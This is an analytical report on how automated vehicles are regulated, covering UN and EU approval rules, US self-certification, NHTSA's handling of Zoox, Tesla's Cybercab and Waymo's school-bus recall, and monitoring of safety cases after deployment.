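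In a paper of 30 September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. It asked whether the section on assessment should be kept, changed or removed. Two assessors could reasonably fill such a gap in different ways, and a manufacturer refused approval could argue that the regulation never required the check it had failed.

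The EU had a similar problem with its 2022 regulation, which has evidently taken years to interpret even though member states share a legal system for approvals. The Commission's research centre published a first interpretation in 2024 and an addendum on safety management systems and remote management in early 2025. Later that year, JRC (2025) added guidance on the operational design domain and on the tests that approval authorities carry out themselves.

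Many carmakers will buy an automated driving system (ADS) from a supplier. A paper from the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency considers whether an authority could approve the ADS as a separate unit, so that the supplier would go through the assessment once rather than for every model that uses its system. But it warns that a supplier might withhold information, that requirements are hard to split between the two companies and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, if the carmaker mounted a sensor lower than the supplier had assumed, the supplier's evidence about detecting children behind parked cars would no longer apply, and both companies might miss the problem.

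Even an assessor with full access mostly sees what the developer chose to measure. Repeating the developer's tests can expose a false result, but it can't reveal a test the developer left out because it expected the vehicle to fail. Cruise's incomplete account of its 2023 crash shows how much omissions can matter. To guard against them, an authority can ask for the complete list of planned tests before the manufacturer runs them, and for raw recordings from drives that the assessor picks. It could also hire a team to look for failures without telling the manufacturer where the team will look.

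The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) found a different gap when it commented on a draft EU act. The draft required vehicles to anticipate danger but did not explicitly require this ability to be assessed. Koopman found the same weakness in comparisons based on reaction time, which ignore how the vehicle was driving before the emergency.

### When one authority decides for many

Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from filing dozens of separate applications and smaller countries the cost of examining every system. It also lets one lenient authority open many markets. If ten authorities each had a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a serious flaw, and their mistakes were independent, a manufacturer that kept applying until one of them approved the flawed vehicle would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. Authorities can lower this chance by sharing every refusal and the reasons for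 it, but they can do less about a manufacturer that applies only once, to the authority most likely to accept its definition of a careful driver.

Countries that receive an approval may not be able to check it. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to receiving authorities, and the UK replied that it applied only to authorities that grant approvals. Australia is a party to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals. Such countries can still restrict how vehicles operate on their roads, but they need to know what the granting authority examined, and a certificate alone doesn't show this.

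An approval granted in one country may cover driving in another, where traffic rules may differ. ETSC considers an audit of the manufacturer's documents insufficient to show that a vehicle can handle these differences. It wants authorities to test the vehicle on the roads of each country the approval covers, and to check that the vehicle recognises when it crosses a border and adapts. This would bring back some of the separate testing that mutual recognition was meant to avoid, but a vehicle that misreads a foreign priority sign is dangerous even if its home approval was thorough.

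How far recognition should extend to the SMS is also unsettled. In September 2026, associations of carmakers and suppliers opposed a proposal to have the same authority certify a manufacturer's management systems and approve its vehicle type. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that uses several authorities might need two or three approvals of one management system. The associations also noted that nobody has worked out what happens to the other certificates if an authority challenges one of them. Mutual recognition of the SMS is a listed topic for the next phase of the UN work.

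The same list includes system updates, which matter because the developer will soon change the system that an authority approves. The EU ties each approval to an identification number for the relevant software. Assessing every update afresh might delay a safety fix by months, but without any new assessments the approved system could gradually turn into one that no assessor had examined. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed that authorities assess how a manufacturer manages data, training, testing and changes to its AI models, so that they would not have to approve each new model. This would be quick, but it would rely on the SMS audit, the part of the assessment where assessors can most easily mistake well-kept plans for safe working practices.

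## Self-certification, state permits and enforcement in the United States

No American federal agency has to approve a vehicle before it is sold, whereas a European authority can refuse one at that stage. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and NHTSA can check the claim afterwards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well an ADS drives. States control who may drive on their roads, and their requirements for driverless vehicles differ widely.

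### Why no federal driving test exists

Federal law requires safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own vehicle and know whether it passes. A maximum stopping distance is objective in this sense, but "at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver" is not, because two honest engineers could test the same vehicle and disagree.

A proposed change to the brake standard, FMVSS 135, shows that the standards do not test whether an ADS decides to brake when it should. According to the law firm Covington (2026), NHTSA would stop requiring a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, but would keep the same stopping distances. NHTSA calls whether the ADS applies the brakes at the right moment "an independent question". A robotaxi could therefore meet the standard by stopping within the required distance on command, even if its ADS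 would fail to brake for a child in the road.

NHTSA can treat an ADS's bad driving as a safety defect, but usually only once there is evidence from the road. In May 2026 it began investigating Avride, whose vehicles had crashed in Texas. NHTSA was concerned, according to Covington, about how they changed lanes, responded to vehicles entering their lane and dealt with stationary objects partly blocking it, all skills that a driving examiner would check before issuing a licence.

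Federal law does not require developers to submit a finished safety case to NHTSA. The agency can demand documents during an investigation, so it may not see the safety case until after someone has been hurt.

The focus on equipment also produces odd results. If a developer installs the same ADS in an ordinary SUV and in a pod without a steering wheel, it can deploy any number of the SUVs without an exemption. It needs an exemption for the pods, and the law then caps how many it can deploy, even though both vehicles drive equally well.

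### Zoox and the exemption

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no driving controls. It certified the vehicle itself in 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), the dispute lasted about two years, until Zoox changed course. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a vehicle without a driver needs certain hand and foot controls, windscreen wipers and mirrors.

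In August 2025, NHTSA allowed Zoox to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads without charging for rides. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with the federal standards, according to the US Department of Transportation. A month later, Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption, which permits paid service with a limited number of vehicles. More than a hundred people and organisations commented on the application. Disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported it, while trade unions criticised it.

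NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility and brakes. It runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The legal test was whether the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, NHTSA's administrator, Morrison, said that the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately".

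NHTSA therefore attached conditions on driving to the exemption. It will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the ADS matures. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where its vehicles run. Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it found major safety problems. The cap on vehicle numbers hardly matters yet, since Zoox had 105 vehicles when it recalled its fleet in July.

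These conditions are the closest NHTSA comes to licensing a driver, and it could impose them only because Zoox's vehicle lacks ordinary equipment. Waymo's much larger fleet needs no such authorisation because its vehicles have steering wheels. NHTSA is now rewriting the equipment standards, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the new standards are finished. The agency would then lose this way of supervising how new vehicles drive, unless it had driving standards ready.

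### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable federal standards, an approach that Zoox had abandoned. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to the vehicle.

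Tesla's certification is probably weakest on brakes, because FMVSS 135 requires a foot control and the Cybercab has none. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026) identifies three other standards that assume a human driver, covering controls and displays, rear visibility, and warning lights for stability control. Tesla has not published its reasoning, but it could argue that the foot-control requirement does not apply to a vehicle without a driver.

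NHTSA rejected a similar argument from Zoox. It is also amending the brake standard to remove the foot-control requirement, which suggests it thinks the current text applies to driverless vehicles. But an agency can amend a rule just to remove doubt, and a court could still prefer Tesla's reading. Former senior NHTSA officials told Reuters that the agency has not always won disputes over certification, according to The Business Times. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply.

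On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, asking whether it had used physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis for each standard. The agency also asked whether Tesla had certified the Cybercab with temporary driving controls and then removed them. Removing them might violate a separate ban on disabling safety equipment. Federal law prohibits a company from issuing a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or materially misleading.

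The fine for failing to answer is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million. A single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, so the fine alone puts little pressure on a company as large as Tesla.

Tesla responded by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to treat the entire response as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Tesla left a 30-page guide for emergency responders public. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information. NHTSA's chief counsel can accept the request or require a public version. As of early November, the agency had not said that the Cybercab failed any standard.

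Meanwhile, Tesla can add as many vehicles as it wants. Texas had 45 registered Cybercabs on 4 September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026), but EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that Tesla planned to start delivering them to customers by the end of the year. Koopman warned that Tesla could "flood the market" while regulators spent years resolving the dispute. Tesla could pass the audit without showing that the Cybercab drives safely, because the audit concerns the certification.

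### Federal plans and their status

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme for overseeing automated vehicles. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Industry comments suggested that few companies would take part, and safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak. The two objections are closely related, because a developer has little reason to accept extra scrutiny when its rivals can deploy without it.

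These are the main federal measures:

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| AV STEP | Withdrawn in June 2026 | Voluntary federal oversight programme |
| Changes to equipment standards | Five standards in proposals from March to June 2026; others announced | Remove requirements that assume a human driver |
| New NHTSA guidance | Open for comment since 31 July 2026 | Voluntary advice on remote assistance, safety management systems and other topics |
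| Performance standards for ADSs | In preparation | Binding federal requirements for driving |
| GTR 26 | US voted in favour in June 2026 | No legal force until NHTSA makes its own rules |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Approved by a House committee in May 2026 | Federal safety rules for commercial automated vehicles, which could override some state rules |
| SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Before Congress in June 2026 | Requires NHTSA to regulate the safety of automated vehicles; lets developers remove manual controls |
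| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 | Before Congress in June 2026 | One-year deadline for decisions on exemptions |

The performance standards matter most because they would be the first binding federal rules on how an ADS drives. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE to gather data for the standards. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The consortium was announced in July 2026, so if it takes its full three years, it will finish about six months after that deadline. The timetable looks optimistic, given that NHTSA wrote in January 2025 that the necessary data, methods and metrics did not yet exist.

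The SELF DRIVE Act would also require developers to prepare a safety case. That alone would change little at Waymo or Aurora, which already write safety cases. The effect would depend on whether NHTSA had to read the safety case before deployment, and whether it could stop a release when the argument was weak.

Trucks also fall under another agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, some of whose rules are also written for a human driver. Aurora sought an exemption from rules on warning signals for its driverless trucks and sued after the agency refused. Aurora dropped the lawsuit in October 2025, and in January 2026 the agency granted a temporary waiver that other operators could also use.

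### What states require

California requires two permissions for a commercial robotaxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may drive without a human, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Revised rules that the DMV first proposed in April 2025 would require permit applicants to submit a safety case, so the DMV would receive the developer's argument before driverless operation began. The rules would also allow penalties short of suspending a whole permit, such as limits on fleet size or operating area.

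Suspending a permit in California can be much faster than a federal defect investigation. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the 2023 crash, without first having to prove that the vehicles had a defect under federal law. But California, like Europe, needs assessors who can judge a safety case.

State permission also depends partly on federal rules. Zoox (2025) asked California's utilities commission to excuse it from inspections of horns, wipers and mirrors that its vehicles lacked. It argued that California exempts automated vehicles from such equipment rules if they otherwise comply with federal regulations. After the federal exemption in July 2026, Zoox still had to satisfy regulators in California and Nevada before it could charge for rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

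Texas relies much more on companies' own declarations. State law requires neither a human driver nor a driving licence when an ADS is engaged. Under a law passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation for commercial driverless service, but it gets this largely by declaring that its vehicles can obey traffic law, reach an MRC and meet federal standards. Texas has in effect extended self-certification from equipment to driving. The state can suspend an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab broke a federal standard, Tesla's declaration to Texas would also be in doubt.

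Companies can accumulate driverless miles sooner under the Texan system, while California is more likely to find a flaw in a company's safety argument before anyone gets hurt. Consumer Reports (2026) cites its own national survey, in which 52 per cent of adults wanted local governments to keep the power to decide whether and how automated vehicles use their roads, and 21 per cent did not.

### Whether anyone should have to read a safety case

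When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft of GTR 26 in early 2026, most of the more than sixty responses were broadly favourable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members include carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, supported the US vote for the text. So the main disagreement was over how the United States should apply the regulation, especially the safety case.

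Consumer Reports wants independent assessment of safety cases, either by experts or under NHTSA's direction. It argues that without this, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. The objection is serious because the developer also sets the level of acceptable risk. Consumer Reports also says a safety case should not excuse a vehicle from meeting the equipment standards.

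The Alliance accepts that manufacturers should write safety cases, but wants NHTSA to require them through a documentation rule and to audit them without holding up deployment. It argues that prior review amounts to type approval, for which NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff. According to the Alliance, no authority anywhere can yet assess safety cases as deeply as the UN text would require. The text also sets no deadline for a decision and provides no appeal, so a slow review could delay a system that would prevent injuries.

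The Cybercab audit shows the drawback of checking vehicles after deployment. Tesla carried passengers for eight weeks before its answers were due, and those answers concerned equipment, which is much easier to judge than a learned driving policy. A lack of qualified assessors is a good reason to start prior review with the riskiest deployments, but a weaker reason to rule it out altogether, because auditors need the same skills after deployment.

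The Alliance and Consumer Reports both criticise the comparison with a competent and careful driver because the draft does not explain how to measure it. The Alliance would rely for now on "absence of unreasonable risk", which is established in American law but also sets no numerical threshold. Consumer Reports asks for objective criteria that would let manufacturers certify compliance and NHTSA check it. In its survey, 79 per cent of adults at least somewhat supported a "vision test" to show that a vehicle can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test would suit the American system better than a general standard of careful driving, although it would cover only part of the driving task.

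The Alliance's strongest argument is that the threat of lawsuits may stop engineers from writing down their doubts about safety. In the United States, an injured person's lawyers can often obtain a company's internal documents, including the doubts recorded in its safety case. The draft's rule that an ADS "shall not cause collisions" adds to the legal risk, because a company whose ADS causes one may appear to have broken an absolute rule. The Alliance therefore wants protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court. Full protection, however, could prevent an injured person from showing that the company knew about the danger.

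The two sides are closer than they seem on who should review a safety case. The Alliance would allow internal reviewers if they are sufficiently separate from the developers, as Koopman's UL 4600 does. Consumer Reports would still want to know whether management could release the vehicle over the reviewers' objections.

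## Monitoring, reporting and recalls after deployment

A safety case reviewed before deployment describes software that the developer will soon replace. A claim that was true at launch can become false after an update or a move to a new city, so the developer has to keep checking whether it still holds. Agency documents about Waymo vehicles that passed stopped school buses record in unusual detail how Waymo did this and where it fell short.

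### From a crossed threshold to a new release

In the earlier example of a child running out from behind a parked car, the invented safety case claimed that the ADS registers the child within 0.3 seconds. The safety performance indicator (SPI) for that claim allowed at most 1 per cent of detections to be late. Suppose the share of late detections rises to 1.4 per cent after an update. The developer first checks that the rise is real and not caused by a change in how the software measures it. It then reopens the detection claim and every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the vehicle may pass parked cars at 6 metres per second.

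Until engineers find the cause, the fleet has to drive only in ways that the remaining evidence supports. If late detections take up to 0.5 seconds, the safe passing speed under the same formula falls to 4.6 metres per second (10 miles an hour). Managers could also keep the fleet out of school streets or return to the previous software. Engineers then test any fix on the recordings that revealed the problem and repeat the other release tests, because a change to detection can also cause false stops. The developer closes the claim only when new evidence supports it, and continues to monitor the SPI afterwards.

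The process depends on choosing the right indicators. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe a method from a German research project with four prototype vehicles. Safety engineers work down from hazards and claims, while specialists in each function work up from the ways it can fail. The safety engineers might want to know how often the ADS misses a pedestrian on a crossing. The vehicle cannot measure this directly while driving, because it has no record of a pedestrian it missed. The specialists therefore propose substitutes, such as disagreement among several perception models, or the weather and time of day, which affect how well perception works.

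A substitute measure, such as disagreement between models, can look normal while the real problem gets worse, because models that all miss the same pedestrian don't disagree. Schubert and colleagues assume that companies have their own processes for choosing indicators, but they know of none that is public.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's vehicles had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the automated driving system predicted what other road users intended to do. The system could then classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and drive it past the extended stop arm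 to clear the road.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a vehicle slows to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then drives on |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
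| 5 to 17 November | All affected vehicles receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Every vehicle had received the fix more than three weeks before Waymo filed the recall, and none had to go to a workshop. The filing put the defect on the public record and committed Waymo to a stated remedy, which NHTSA could check.

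By late January 2026, Waymo vehicles had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. None of the Austin incidents involved a collision. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

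On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

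Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next eight, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to fewer than four. Waymo's statement is about citations, which require somebody to record and report a violation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

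### The claim that failed

A safety case might claim that the ADS stops for a school bus with active signals and waits until they are off. That claim depends on at least three subclaims: the ADS recognises the signals, it prioritises waiting over clearing the road, and if it asks a human about the signals, it does not pass the bus because of a wrong answer. The August release made the second subclaim false.

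On 12 January 2026, a different part of the argument failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo vehicle that was the first to stop for a bus on a wide Austin street. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix could have worked as intended without preventing this. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo vehicle.

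Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, three months before the faulty release. Any of those nine violations that happened before the release must have had another cause too. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause. It is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

The obvious SPI is the share of buses with active signals that the fleet passes illegally. Waymo evidently tracked something similar, since a rise in such events led its engineers to the fault. But a change in this rate can take weeks to detect. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 such buses a week and normally passes one illegally, and a bad release raises this to three. With an alarm set at four or more a week, about 2 per cent of normal weeks would trigger it, but only 35 per cent of weeks after the bad release would.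 Counting over four weeks, with an alarm at nine, gives a similar false-alarm rate and detects the bad release 84 per cent of the time. By then, the fleet would have illegally passed about 12 buses. For a rule that protects children, a single confirmed violation is probably a better reason to reopen the claim than a rise in the rate.

An automatic count could also miss violations like the one in January. If the software counted only buses that the ADS or the remote agent had classified as having active signals, it would have recorded that case as a lawful pass. Cameras on the buses caught the violation because they did not depend on Waymo's interpretation of the scene. A developer can get a similar check by having people, or a separate model, review a sample of all school bus encounters, including those the ADS classified as normal.

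### Who could have stopped the vehicles

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling by bus. According to CBS News, a district spokesperson said that Waymo had "refused to cease operations" at those times. The district could film the violations and report them to the police, but it had no authority over the fleet.

On 24 November 2025, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating at those times, and whether it planned a recall. She did not order either. NHTSA can order a recall only after formally finding a defect. The NTSB has no enforcement powers, though companies typically adopt its recommendations, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Under a 2025 law, Texas can suspend a company's authorisation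 if its vehicles endanger the public. In practice, only Waymo could have taken the vehicles off the road the same day.

According to NHTSA, Waymo has restricted its fleet over other faults. After finding that its vehicles might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent remedy. When vehicles risked entering closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving until it had a fix. A similar restriction for the school bus fault would have covered a few hours on school days.

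Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended its record of illegally passing school buses by saying that it performed better than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin. If he is right, replacing robotaxis with human drivers could have put more children at risk. But human drivers make far more trips, so comparing the totals requires knowing how many school buses each group encountered, and Waymo has not published that figure. Comparing the ADS with average drivers also sets a low standard, because a careful driver would almost never break this rule.

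Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stop operating when it has proof that its software is breaking road rules. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the vehicles. A developer could set such criteria before launch, for example by committing to avoid streets with active school buses after two confirmed violations. Such a commitment would be easier to defend than a decision its managers made under commercial pressure.

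### Near misses as a warning

A school bus violation is a leading indicator because it reveals a danger before anyone gets hurt, whereas crashes and injuries are lagging indicators. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented a study of possible leading indicators to a UN working group in October 2026. The study used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from volunteers' everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

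The study tested how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. It scored each one by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous by that measurement than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883. Time to collision, how long until two vehicles would meet at their present speeds, scored 0.832.

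These scores are good for sorting recordings, but predicting crashes is much harder because crashes are rare. An indicator with an area of 0.883 might flag 80 per cent of crashes and 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches contain ten crashes. The indicator would flag eight of them, along with about 200,000 normal stretches, so only about one flag in 25,000 would be followed by a crash.

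The gap to the vehicle ahead always shrinks just before a rear-end crash, so an indicator can score well by detecting a crash that has already become unavoidable. To show that headway predicts crashes, researchers would have to check whether fleets or software versions with more short gaps in one month have more crashes in later months. The recordings also come from human drivers, and an ADS that reacts faster than they do may be able to follow more closely at the same risk. Neither indicator would have revealed the school bus fault, because a vehicle can illegally pass a stopped bus when the road ahead is empty.

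### What companies report and vehicles record

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve an ADS. Since an amendment in June 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes and may report lesser ones monthly. Waymo told NHTSA about the child in Santa Monica on the day of the crash and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened its investigation based on that report. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA asked to continue collecting such reports for three more years, with lighter requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

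The order does not cover a vehicle that breaks the law without crashing. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency opened its school bus evaluation after a media report about one incident. Waymo's first known case was almost four weeks old by then. NHTSA judged at the time that similar incidents were likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, but it had no reports it could use to count them. Requiring companies to report every traffic violation would produce too many trivial reports. A short list of serious violations, such as passing a school bus or ignoring a railway barrier, would be easier to handle.

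The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report listed occurrences. One is an ADS's failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN term for a stable stopped state, when one is necessary. SAE noted that manufacturers need not report a stop in an unsafe place. The European Commission proposed changes to the monitoring and reporting rules in October 2026. Reporting deadlines matter as much as the list of occurrences, because an annual summary could reach an authority long after a restriction would have been useful. Waymo, for example, took 56 days from the first known case to the last vehicle's update.

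Investigators also need data from the vehicle. UN rules distinguish between two kinds of recorder:

| Recorder | What it stores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data storage system for automated driving | Times of events such as the ADS switching on or off | Why the ADS chose a manoeuvre |
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | Incidents that don't trigger it |

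The impact of hitting a child hardly slows a car, so a recorder triggered by a sudden change in speed may not save any data. A new UN group on event data recorders, due to first meet on 30 November 2026, may take up this problem. The Netherlands has proposed that it draft requirements for automated vehicles and consider more sensitive triggers, additional data and protection against fire after a crash. These recorders would not explain why a vehicle passed a school bus, so investigators would need the developer's own logs, including its exchanges with remote staff.

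### Safety cases that update themselves

In most companies, a person has to notice that an SPI has crossed its threshold and work out which parts of the safety case it affects. Researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases, in which software does some of this work. The framework by Abeywickrama and colleagues can reopen a claim when confidence in it drops too low. It also attaches monitors to the assumptions behind claims, and each monitor has an identifier that links its logs to a particular box in the safety case diagram. When an assumption fails, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log.

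After a software change or repeated alarms, engineers collect the reopened claims, logs and incident reports. The framework then sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers prioritize these by how critical each claim is and how much work it would take to produce new evidence. Software can automatically repeat proofs that take little work, and people review the most critical claims.

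Even the part that Abeywickrama and colleagues have built, which works before deployment, is only partly automatic. Results from one of their two verification tools update the safety argument automatically, but someone has to link the other tool's results by hand. The argument for a city robotaxi contains far more claims than the one for their inspection robot, and much of its evidence comes from road driving and simulation, which software can't simply recalculate as it can a proof.

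Even with better tools, the software could reopen only claims that somebody has written down and connected to a measurement. After the November fix, it might have closed the claim about school buses because the known fault no longer appeared in tests, even though remote agents could still give wrong answers. It would be safer to let software reopen claims but leave closing them to people who have looked for other causes.

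### Controlling software updates

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update without further approval. In September 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to the provisions on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, Waymo needed no federal approval for either the August release or the fix.

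Assessing what an update affects is the difficult step. The August release changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. An engineer could reasonably have concluded that this did not affect the rule about school buses, but it caused an older feature to override that rule. An authority that relied on such an assessment would not have seen the update before its release.

Releasing an update to part of the fleet first can reveal common faults but may miss rare ones. In the hypothetical fleet that meets 1,000 buses a week, 5 per cent of the vehicles would meet about 50. If the new software passed three buses in every 1,000 illegally, there would be an 86 per cent chance of no violation in the first week of a trial on those vehicles and a 55 per cent chance of none in four weeks.

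Replaying past bus encounters on the new software would be quicker, but the tests would need to run long enough to show what the vehicle does after stopping. In the August fault, vehicles often slowed or stopped correctly and then set off too early, so a test that ended when the vehicle stopped would have passed the faulty release.
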